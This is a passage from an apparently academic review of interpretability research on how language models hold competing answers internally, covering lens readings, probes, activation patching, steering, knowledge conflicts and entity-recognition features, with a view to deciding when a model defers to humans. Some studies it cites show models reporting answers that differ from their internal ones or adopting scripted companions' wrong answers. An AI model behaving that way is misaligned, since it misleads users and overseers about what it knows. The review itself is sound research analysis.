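An average can hide how much the answers conflict on individual questions. Suppose that at layer 20 the eventual answer has a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The average is 0.5, the same as if the probability were 0.5 on every question. Kim and colleagues also merged the losing options into one line. If the chosen letter has 0.45, it may face one rival at 0.45 and two at 0.05, or three at about 0.18 each. The merged line is the same in both cases, although only the first includes a serious rival.

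The same problem affects *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. The models got 144 of 200 questions wrong when the right option was the shortest. In those errors, the late layers lowered the right option to 0.10 and raised the wrong options to an average of 0.31, but an average can't show whether one wrong option was far ahead of the others.

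Prediction depth avoids this averaging because it is computed for each question separately. However, it doesn't measure how close the competing answers were. When two options are nearly tied, the depth is large if the leading option changes in a late layer, but small if the same option stays slightly ahead throughout. The tuned lens may also have made the paths look more alike than they were, if it showed the final answer too early.

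Error is also an imperfect stand-in for uncertainty, because some guesses are right and some errors are confident. Suppose a model answers 50% of four-option questions confidently and correctly, guesses at random on 40%, and answers 10% confidently but wrongly. It gets 60% right, but one in six of those right answers is a lucky guess, and a quarter of its errors are confident. Any difference in depth between guesses and confident answers would then shrink by about 42% when researchers compare errors with right answers instead. This weakens the study's conclusion that uncertainty hardly affects the path through the layers. The problem matters less for deferral, where the aim is to catch errors, including confident ones.

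Averaged paths do sometimes separate. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the logit lens on a 28-layer model instructed to avoid a particular word. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell in cases where the model avoided it, but kept rising in cases where the model produced it. Without the instruction, the same two groups of cases had followed nearly identical paths. Here the researchers knew in advance which word to track, and that word competed directly with the instruction.

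### Rival answers on individual questions

Several studies from 2026 track each candidate answer separately. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used the logit lens to rank all four options at every layer, testing four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The ranking fluctuated and then settled sharply at one layer, often the same one across datasets. In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 of 36. On common-sense questions, the lens reading's accuracy averaged 26% before that layer, about chance, and 87% from that layer on.

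Many early changes of leader are therefore uninformative. If the readings before layer 25 are no better than chance, a switch from B to C at layer 10 is weak evidence of real support for either answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answers competed for longer. On the same dataset, the eventual answer still had an average rank of 1.52 at the settling layer, so other options often ranked above it there. Changes after the settling layer are therefore better candidates for internal conflict than changes across the whole network.

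Ranade tracks each candidate answer on each question and finds several patterns among errors. For one question about a birthplace, the correct answer, Vestfold, scored highest in the earliest layers but gradually fell behind Oslo, the model's final answer. This early lead is weak evidence because the logit lens is least reliable in those layers. Another question asked whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. "Yes" led through almost all the layers before the last ones switched to "not both drinks". Ranade treats "yes" as the truthful answer, but a gin and tonic contains no tequila, so the switch isn't good evidence that the model discarded the truth.

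TRACE, Ranade's method, also computes how many independent ways the candidates compete on a question. It takes their scores at a range of middle layers, subtracts each layer's average and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the matrix that records how the candidates' scores vary together. The effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

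It equals 1 when one fixed pattern of preference among the candidates changes only in strength or direction from layer to layer. With $n$ candidates it can reach $n-1$. With only two candidates it is always 1, even if the leading candidate changes at every layer. It therefore measures how varied the competition is and can miss a simple reversal.

TRACE uses these paths to correct a model's answers. Across 15 models and three benchmarks, it raised the share of questions on which the true answer scored highest, with an average gain of 12.26 percentage points. The layers therefore contain useful information about competing answers. But when several candidates compete, TRACE overrules the output only if the final probabilities are also uncertain, so the gain doesn't measure what the layers add beyond output confidence.

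In a more controlled study, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured how often the right answer is decodable when a model gets a question wrong. They tested eight models on 500 factual questions each. They counted the right answer as decodable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. Using several methods to read the model's internal states guards against mistaking one method's quirks for a property of the model.

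| Method of reading the state | Errors with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| Logit lens, tuned lens and trained probe all agree | 10–16% |

Guessing among nine answers would succeed 11% of the time, close to the rate for the probe trained on random labels. The probe trained on real labels did better, which is good evidence that some right answers are present. It is much less clear which errors have a right answer present, because the three methods agreed on far fewer questions than each one flagged.

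A right answer that is readable in the model's layers may still have been a weak competitor, because it has to beat the decoys but need not come close to the wrong answer the model gave. Ruscio and Thompson compared the right answer with its strongest alternative at the output by subtracting the alternative's logit from the right answer's. In 67% to 82% of errors, the model's average final state over all the questions already favoured the wrong token, so part of a competing answer's support can come from a general preference for common words.

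They also raised the right answer's support in the final state to the level typical of correct answers. Its first token then became the model's top choice in 83% to 92% of errors, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. Readable errors were no easier to repair than others that started with a similar margin. The experiment requires the right answer, which a deployed system doesn't have. To use readability to decide when to defer, researchers would also need to know how often wrong rivals are equally readable when the model is right.

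Small technical mistakes can distort such readings. An earlier version of the study normalised the final state twice, and its reconstructed top answer matched the model's real one in only 16% to 88% of a test sample. After the mistake was corrected, the two matched in 96% to 100%.

### An abandoned reading that stays in the context

An answer can also keep its influence at an earlier word instead of an earlier layer. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation and then force a correction. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the man seems to be hunting the deer until "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause.

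Ding measured whether the abandoned reading affected later text. After the sentence came a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and the measure was

$$L = \log P(\text{washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{washed, the baby})$$

A higher $L$ means that the model leans towards treating the baby as the thing washed. To separate the abandoned reading from the effects of a missing comma or a particular verb, Ding compared sentences with and without the comma, and with verbs like "slept" that can't take an object:

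$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

This difference was positive in all 22 models in the main test, and clearly positive in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. This average is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

Ding then used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another and measures how the output changes, to find where the effect came from. Ding replaced the states at "the deer" with states from a version of the sentence with a comma, where the deer is the subject from the start. This left an average of 37% of the effect across nine models. In the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it left about 1%, with a margin of error reaching just over 20%. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" instead left the average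 effect intact.

This happens because a transformer computes the states at "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and later words can't change them. Those states remain available to all later text, even though the states after "ran" reflect the corrected reading.

Explicit corrections leave a similar trace. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still gave Thursday more weight than they did after a context that mentioned it as the day of a dinner.

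The garden-path study is strong evidence that models can retain support for an interpretation they have rejected, and that this support can affect their behaviour. It doesn't show that the support predicts errors. When models answered questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?", their tendency to say yes wasn't positively related to the rejected interpretation's effect on later text. So even two measures of the same rejected interpretation may identify different sentences.

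### Decodable answers and used answers

Patching can test whether the model uses an answer that a lens decodes. Lincroft and colleagues inserted the state at "Tower" from their Eiffel Tower prompt into a prompt about the Colosseum. The output changed from "Rome" to "Paris", although the lens had ranked "Paris" only third in that state, so the lens's top-ranked answer did not predict the state's effect.

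A decodable answer may also be only what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) took readings just before a reasoning model mentioned an option it would later reject. These readings recovered that option 79% of the time and the model's final choice only 30% of the time. Different decoding methods can also disagree. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens and Patchscopes, which inserts a model's internal state into a second prompt designed to reveal its content, agreed on about 75% of reasoning steps.

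A model can also use information that a lens doesn't show. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that a probe placed at the end of each option could predict which one the model would choose. The model may therefore select an option's content before it attaches the letter, and an experiment that uses a lens to track only answer letters would miss that choice.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) told a model to report a given letter regardless of its own answer. A lens reading at a layer fixed in advance failed to rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases, although the researchers knew that the two letters differed.

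Ni and Zou then looked for a premise instead of a letter. A model first completed a statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted companions then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and some models adopted it. Ni and Zou measured how often the original premise, here Spain, was still among the top 100 words at chosen layers, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country. In runs where Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer, the difference was 0.85 with the Jacobian lens and 0.06 with the logit lens. For Gemma-4-E4B, it was 0.24 and 0.05. A rival can therefore show up clearly with one lens and barely with another, though some of this gap depends on the cut-off at 100 words.

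Adding the premise's direction to the state restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. It had no such effect in Gemma. On average, models that adopted their companions' answer represented both their own premise and the one behind that answer. Internal conflict requires both to be present in the same run, which Ni and Zou did not test.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.03 when its earlier answer was visible in the conversation and 0.25 when the researchers hid it. A low score therefore doesn't prove that there is no competing answer. This is a problem for deferral, because a system that answers whenever a lens shows no conflict will also answer when the lens misses a conflict.

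## Experiments that plant two conflicting answers

Researchers can create a conflict, for example by giving a model a document that contradicts a fact it learned in training. They then know in advance which two answers to look for. But many of these studies measure only which answer the model gives, not whether both answers had support in the same run.

### Memory against the prompt

A typical prompt states a false fact and then asks the model to repeat it, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model answers "Paris" if it uses its memory and "Rome" if it copies the prompt. Jin and others (2024) used patching to find attention heads that affect this choice. They sorted these heads into memory heads, which promote the remembered answer, and context heads, which promote the prompt's answer. Removing one type of head should make the model favor the other type's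 answer, and it often did when the false claim was a single sentence.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep these roles when a whole persuasive paragraph supports the false claim. They multiplied the output of a component $M$ by a factor $\alpha$ and measured the average change in the probability of an answer $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(y \mid x,\ M \to \alpha M) - P(y \mid x)\right]$$

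Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the component. If this makes the remembered answer less likely, the component was supporting it. The table shows the effect of removing each of four influential heads in Gemma-2b on questions about capitals.

| Head (layer, number) | One sentence: prompt's answer | Paragraph: prompt's answer | Paragraph: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
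| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the prompt made its claim in one sentence, removing any of the four heads helped the prompt's answer, so all four had been suppressing it. (Li and colleagues call them context heads, which seems backwards.) When the prompt used a paragraph instead, removing the last two hurt its answer, so a fixed label doesn't describe what these heads do.

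Li and colleagues conclude that a head can carry both memory and context. The table shows only that a head's role depends on the prompt, not that it supports both answers in one run. Their mathematical model comes closer to showing this. It is a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that learns both to recall facts and to copy a word that followed an earlier cue. When a prompt calls for both, the second head attends to the fact's subject and to the word to be copied, and adds both answers to the residual stream. The copied answer wins if

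$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how much attention goes to the copied word and the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly the head writes each answer. This is internal conflict inside a single head. However, the two sides of the inequality are also proportional to the answers' final scores, so in this small model the output margin would already reveal the conflict.

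The changing roles also explain why removing more heads can help less. When Gemma-2b was given a persuasive paragraph, the probability of the remembered answer rose from 0.03 to 0.24 after Li and colleagues removed the three best heads, but only to 0.14 after they removed ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

Their method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), avoids this problem. It uses four example questions to find about five heads whose effect is consistent across all types of conflict. It saves those heads' outputs while the model runs unchanged, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. The correction therefore doesn't depend on how earlier corrections have altered the heads. Across six sets of facts, when a persuasive paragraph contradicted the correct answer, Gemma-2b still gave that answer 0.2% of the time without the method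 and 73.4% with it. A single-run version reached 52.7%. JuICE can also make the model favour the prompt. On five other datasets, it raised the average share of answers that followed the prompt from 45.0% to 66.2%.

The remembered answer is therefore often recoverable even when the model almost never outputs it. But someone has to specify which source JuICE should favour, and a system that could already make that choice correctly would have less need to defer to humans.

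Some components affect both which source a model answers from and its output confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied entropy neurons, which are units in the last feed-forward block that change how spread out the output probabilities are but barely change their order. The researchers fixed 12 of these neurons at their average values in Phi-1.5. Of the answers that had matched neither the model's memory nor the prompt, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons. Only 0.4% of remembered answers switched, so these neurons explain little of how the model chooses between memory and the prompt.

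### Memory against memory

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, the researchers planted contradictions in the training data instead. They generated biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them a second biography that changed one fact, such as the person's university. They trained four models, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies, and a control version of each model on a set with only one version of each person's life.

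The researchers then had the models complete sentences about these people and used the logit lens to compute entropy at each layer. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the average entropy fell at the same pace in both twins until layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the clean twin but rose towards 1 in the other. The researchers attribute this rise to probability moving to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern.

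This is good evidence that contradictory training leads to conflict between candidate answers, but weaker evidence that reading the middle layers is useful. The added uncertainty appears just before the output and persists when the model answers, so ordinary output entropy would probably detect much of it.

The researchers also tried to switch a model from one version of a fact to the other by using JuICE to strengthen the 30 heads that contributed most to the losing answer. This worked in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When they repeated the test with contradictions about real people and events, also added through training, the success rate was only 48% to 78%. Heads that contributed strongly to only one of the two answers were also rarer for real facts. Real people and events appear many times in the original training data, in ways that the researchers don't control, so invented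 biographies probably make the two sides look easier to separate than they usually are.

### Document against document

Models often answer from documents that a search system retrieves, and those documents may disagree. Kurfali and Östling, in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, placed three incompatible answers in long documents. The models almost always chose one without any sign of uncertainty. They favoured answers that appeared more often or later in the text.

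Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, looked for this choice inside a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and 24 layers. Each question came with two documents, such as one that dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and one that dated it to 1985. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the tokens in which it gave its answer, separately for answers from Document 1 ($\mu_1$) and Document 2 ($\mu_2$). The difference between the averages defines a direction:

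$$v = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert}$$

At layer 13, an activation's position along $v$ showed which document the model was using, with an AUROC of 0.994 on held-out questions. The AUROC stayed above 0.99 with the documents in reverse order, so the direction doesn't simply record which document came first.

Steering along $v$ also changed which document the model answered from. In a test with 200 prompts, the model answered from Document 2 in 51.5% of cases without steering. Adding $v$ raised this to 74.7% of the answers that clearly followed one document, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. A random direction left it between 51% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering along $v$ changed the source in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction.

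The direction identifies which document the answer followed, but it doesn't measure how close the competition between the two answers was. A near-perfect AUROC is compatible with strong support for the other document's answer or with none. Assefa and Cho also excluded the 119 of 500 answers that didn't clearly follow one document after the reversal, and these may have been the closest cases. The signal is also much weaker at the end of the prompt than during the answer, so a system could use it to hold back a finished answer but not to avoid generating one.

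A related measurement may reflect conflict more directly. Assefa and Cho found about 156 feed-forward neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, whose outputs push along $v$ in one direction or the other. The push was stronger when the documents disagreed than when they agreed or when the model saw only one. Its strength could therefore indicate disagreement, although its direction shows only which answer won.

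Telling the user about the disagreement seems to involve a different signal. When Assefa and Cho instructed the Qwen model to describe any conflict before answering, it did so on only 35.3% of 1,500 questions. A second direction, at layer 17 just before the response, predicted with an AUROC of 0.77 whether the model would mention the conflict. In 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction, the researchers steered it with this direction and another that discourages choosing a side, and it then acknowledged the conflict in 46. This signal is available before the model answers, which is an advantage for deferral, but it is much less accurate than the one for source choice.

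### When instructions conflict

When instructions conflict, no fact about the world can settle which one the model should follow. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues set instructions from a system's operator against instructions from its user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the operator in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on its residual stream identified which side would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A predictor that saw only descriptive data about each trial scored about 0.80, 17 percentage points lower, so the probe's result is less impressive than it looks. Steering raised compliance with the operator from 13.2% to 53.0%. But the directions that best separated the two outcomes steered poorly, so a direction that predicts the choice well doesn't necessarily drive it.

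Instructions can also conflict with retrieved text. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models rules for a task along with retrieved text that was useful but partly broke the rules, such as a classic tiramisu recipe for a vegan cook. Nine models gave valid answers 25.7% of the time on average. The average was 78.2% when the text repeated the rules instead, and 72.8% when it added compatible information. With no retrieved text, it was 32.7%, so most of the gap comes from the help that compatible text provides, and only a small part comes from the conflict.

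Jiang and colleagues measured the contest as the log-probability of valid answers ($Y^+$) minus that of answers that followed the forbidden parts of the text ($Y^-$):

$$m = s(Y^+) - s(Y^-)$$

The difference in $m$ between runs with compatible and conflicting text usually peaked within the first few generated tokens. The researchers copied the residual stream at one of these early steps from a compatible run into a conflicting run. In Gemma-3-12B, this raised $m$ by 4.96, compared with 0.47 when they copied the states at the retrieved text. At these early steps, the model's current state already reflects the bad advice, and there is still time to stop the answer. However, $m$ is itself an output score, and computing it requires a list of the valid and forbidden answers.

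### The right value against a distractor

The prompt can also contain the right answer without contradicting itself. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which KEY1 was "apple" and KEY2 was "banana", with long filler text after each, and then asked for KEY1. In a harder version, they gave the same key several values in turn and asked for the first. The researchers call errors on such tasks procedural hallucinations, because the prompt contains everything needed to determine the answer.

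They separated errors where the model output something other than one of the roughly 50 candidate values from errors where it output the wrong candidate. For the wrong-candidate errors, they trained a linear probe to predict the right value from the model's final layer. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were as follows.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Errors where the probe found the right value |
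|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

In the easiest setting, when the model output the wrong value, its final state usually still contained the right one. At the middle layer, the probe found the right value in only 8.3% of those errors. Rates in the other settings were lower, though still well above chance, so 73.9% looks like a favourable case. The problem also varies between models. Gemma-2-2B got 99.5% of the two-key questions right with 256 filler tokens.

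The probe may have been able to read the right value even when the model was not close to choosing it. In a similar run of the easiest setting, the right value's logit was on average 1.81 below that of the strongest wrong candidate, which corresponds to about a sixth of that candidate's probability. Unlike the model, the probe was also trained on labelled errors, and a predictor trained on the model's full list of output scores might recover the right value too.

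Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct key and value every 128 tokens. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This shows that distance caused the failure, but not that the model had the value and failed to use it, because each repetition supplies the value again. The remedy also requires a system that already has the correct value. The researchers designed controls with uninformative or wrong repetitions but reported results only for correct repetitions.

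### Whether one detector works for every conflict

A deployed system will meet all these conflicts and others that nobody planted, so a detector trained on one kind would ideally recognise the rest. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested this with a probe trained on factual questions about capitals and Olympic winners. The probe learned to tell whether an answer relied on the model's memory or on the conflicting prompt. They then tried it on coding tasks whose prompts said that a familiar Python function no longer existed.

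Probes worked well within each domain, but when they were applied to a new domain, accuracy stayed near 50% at most layers, no better than guessing. The exception was the largest of three Llama models, with 8 billion parameters, where accuracy reached 80.65% within layers 18 to 21. Bae and colleagues averaged over five runs, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. But they found the peak by testing every layer on the new domain, and a deployed system would need to know the right layer in advance. Steering with the transferred probe changed the source in 12.6% of cases in this model and in about 3% in the two smaller ones. This is weak evidence that larger models represent conflict in a more general way, since three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

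Other results suggest that different conflicts have different internal signs. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the probe direction for conflicts between system and user instructions was distinct from the directions for three conflicts between people of different social rank. *Where Knowledge Collides* looked for heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of its conflicts. Patching these shared heads switched the answer in only 5% to 52% of the synthetic cases and 3% to 29% of the real ones. The search was coarse and may have missed a shared mechanism.

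Training one detector on examples of every kind of conflict may be more practical. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for models that reason about images in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*. Their probe distinguished conflicts between image and text, image and memory, and text and memory. When it detected a conflict, it classified the type correctly 99.4% of the time for text against memory and 80.7% for image against memory. Detection was harder, and the probe missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflicting passages.

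Tang and colleagues also distinguish a conflict in the input from one that is active during the run. They counted the planted conflict as active in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. An automated annotator judged this from the model's written reasoning, so a conflict that didn't appear in the text would count as inactive.

Conflicts over software tools provide the most direct evidence for deferral. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) first asked models to call a tool without showing them the available tools. The models often favoured one name. The researchers then supplied a tool list in which the correct tool either matched that name or did the same job under another name and description. A probe at the last token of the prompt distinguished the two cases with about 86% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B.

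Among only the prompts with a conflict, the probe's score predicted a wrong choice of tool with an AUROC of 0.84 for the Llama model and 0.81 for the Qwen model. In the Llama model, the error rate was 19.6% for the fifth of these prompts with the lowest scores and 81.2% for the fifth with the highest. The score therefore does more than detect renamed tools, and it is available before the agent acts. It predicted wrong argument names less accurately, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. To be useful for deferral, it would still have to improve on predictions from output confidence alone on the same prompts.

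Qi and colleagues' method, EscapeGuard, increases the model's attention to the tool descriptions when this score exceeds 0.6. A deferral system could use the same threshold to call a person instead. Across six ways of presenting the tools, EscapeGuard cut the average error rate from 41.4% to 17.2% in the Llama model and from 38.7% to 15.6% in the Qwen model. It also reduced errors on six collections of tools that the researchers had excluded from the probe's training data, which is useful evidence of transfer, but only from one set of tools to another.

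### How often natural errors have a rival answer

Planted conflicts can't show how common conflict is in ordinary use, because the researchers decide how many to include. Tang and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark. Suppose a detector is right 86% of the time, both when there is a conflict and when there isn't, and only 50 of 1,000 ordinary questions involve a conflict. It will flag 43 of those 50 and 133 of the other 950, so about three-quarters of its warnings will be false.

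Planting conflicting answers also guarantees that there is a competing answer to find. In Ruscio and Thompson's study of ordinary factual errors, three reading methods agreed on a right answer in only 10% to 16% of errors, compared with 73.9% for keys and values. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a right answer printed in the prompt is unusually easy to detect. In ordinary use, the strongest competing answer may also be wrong, and there is no list of candidates to check.

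If a model has learned only a popular misconception, or knows nothing about the subject and makes a fluent guess, it may have no second answer with enough support to measure. A policy that deferred to humans only when answers conflicted would miss those errors. Estimating how many there are requires a sample of ordinary questions.

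## Features and components that push towards different responses

A model that guesses about an unfamiliar subject may have no second answer that a lens could detect, but parts of the model can still push towards declining to answer. Researchers have measured this conflict between answering and abstaining in individual features and in the contributions of attention heads and MLP blocks. A related study measured opposition between features without identifying which responses they promote.

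### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model knows anything about a particular person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

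They then recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for known entities was

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names in each group on which feature $j$ was active. Reversing the subtraction gives its score for unknown entities. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so a feature that worked only for films wouldn't qualify. The best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

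Steering the chat model with the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss.

The features also affected recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name by attending to its last token. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature, these heads attended to that token less. The feature may therefore encourage abstention partly by making an answer harder to retrieve.

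A different feature, in the older Gemma 2B chat model, is closer to what a deferral system needs. Ferrando and colleagues measured it just before each answer, excluding questions the model declined, and found that it predicted which answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, the feature responds to undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

### How a misfire produces a false answer

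In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which features stand in for the MLP blocks, and used it to map how the features active on a prompt affect one another and the output. They then tested these maps by changing the features in the original model.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a language model apologised and said it had no record of such a person. Answering and abstaining were in conflict inside the model, because features related to sports pushed towards naming a sport while a group of "can't answer" features pushed towards the apology.

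The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active on any user question, so declining appears to be the default. In the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known entities and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words like "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

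The same mechanism can explain a false answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper he did not write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model apparently treated a familiar name as a known answer. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. It had also declined a similar question about a less famous researcher, for whom none of the known-answer features were active.

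A policy that defers when it finds strong support for two responses could miss this kind of error, because the misfire weakens support for one of them. Recognizing a name without recalling the relevant fact might be a better warning sign. Weak activity in the known-answer features could indicate this, but comparing Jordan with Karpathy isn't enough to set a threshold.

These examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions had to be strong relative to the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, so the circuit they describe is probably only part of the mechanism.

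### Steering beyond the natural range

Ferrando and colleagues steered by adding vectors about twice as long as the activation vector itself. A change that large may affect the model in ways that the feature normally doesn't. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore tested the same features at values they take on real questions.

They paired a question about a known entity, $c_0$, with a matched question about an unknown one, $c_1$. They then copied the feature's value from the second run, $Z_1$, into the first, replacing its original value $Z_0$. If $Y$ is the model's abstention and $D$ is the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, the fraction that the feature reproduces is

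$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]}{D}$$

As a hypothetical example, if the model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 70% of questions about unknown ones, $D$ is 60 percentage points. If copying the feature's value raises the abstention rate for known entities from 10% to 16%, $\rho$ is 6/60, or 0.1.

Che and Li reproduced the strong effect of steering with the unknown-entity feature, but setting the feature to values within its natural range barely changed how often the model abstained. Copying natural values of either published feature between matched questions produced only a small fraction of the difference between them. A separate direction for refusing instructions did change behaviour at natural values, so the test can detect real effects.

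Information about whether an entity is known may be spread over many features. Che and Li also tested the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying values along this direction into a question about a known entity strongly affected abstention, while the reverse swap had little effect. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern. A weak effect from removing a signal doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it, because other components may carry the same information.

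The evidence that models represent whether they recognise a name is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a single feature determines whether they answer. A deferral system could still use such a feature, because a feature can predict errors well without causing them, but the steering results provide little evidence of how well it would predict them.

### Feature rivalry and its measurement

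Harshavardhan proposed that uncertainty should make features compete, regardless of which responses they support. The study used Gemma-2-2B and short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. For each question, Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers and computed the entropy of their first words, divided by $\log 20$ so that it is 0 when every answer begins with the same word and 1 when all 20 begin differently. The study compared 200 questions whose entropy was above 0.7 to 200 whose entropy was below 0.5.

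Within each group, Harshavardhan took up to 300 features at a time from each of 13 layers and correlated the activations of every pair across the questions. The rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry. Rivalry was significantly stronger in the high-entropy group at layer 0 ($p = 5.3 \times 10^{-26}$) and layer 12 ($p = 5.8 \times 10^{-5}$).

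These p-values are much too small. The test treats the correlations between all 44,850 pairs of the 300 features as independent observations, but each feature belongs to 299 pairs, and all the correlations in a group come from the same 200 questions. A sounder test would repeatedly shuffle the 400 questions between the two groups, recompute the scores and count how often this produces a difference at least as large as the original one.

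Two features can also be negatively correlated across questions without conflicting within a run. If some questions are about films and others about cities, a feature for films and a feature for cities will tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are never active together. Drawing both groups from PopQA doesn't rule this out, because the groups may contain different mixes of topics.

The result at layer 0 is especially hard to interpret as conflict between answers. Harshavardhan describes this layer as coming before any attention or feed-forward processing, so the state at the last token would contain nothing about the earlier words of the question, let alone competing answers to it. If the reading was instead taken after the first layer, the difference could still reflect wording.

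The comparison also has limited value as evidence about deferral, because Harshavardhan split the questions by the entropy of the model's own answers. It shows at most that rivalry accompanies uncertainty already visible in the output, not that rivalry detects anything more.

The steering experiment used 20 pairs of rival features from layer 10. For each pair, Harshavardhan added the difference between the two features' directions to the activations and recorded how often the output changed on 50 high-entropy questions. At the lowest strength, this changed 20% of outputs, compared with 14% for a random direction, and the rivalry direction had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. At twice that strength, it had the larger effect in 14 pairs. If the two directions were equally likely to have the larger effect, a result of 14 or more would occur about 6% of the time.

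The experiment counted any change of output as a flip, so it didn't test whether steering moved the model from one candidate answer to the other. A random direction is also a weak control, because the model may be more sensitive to any direction built from its own features than to a random one. Comparing rival pairs with ordinary pairs of active features would test whether the rivalry matters.

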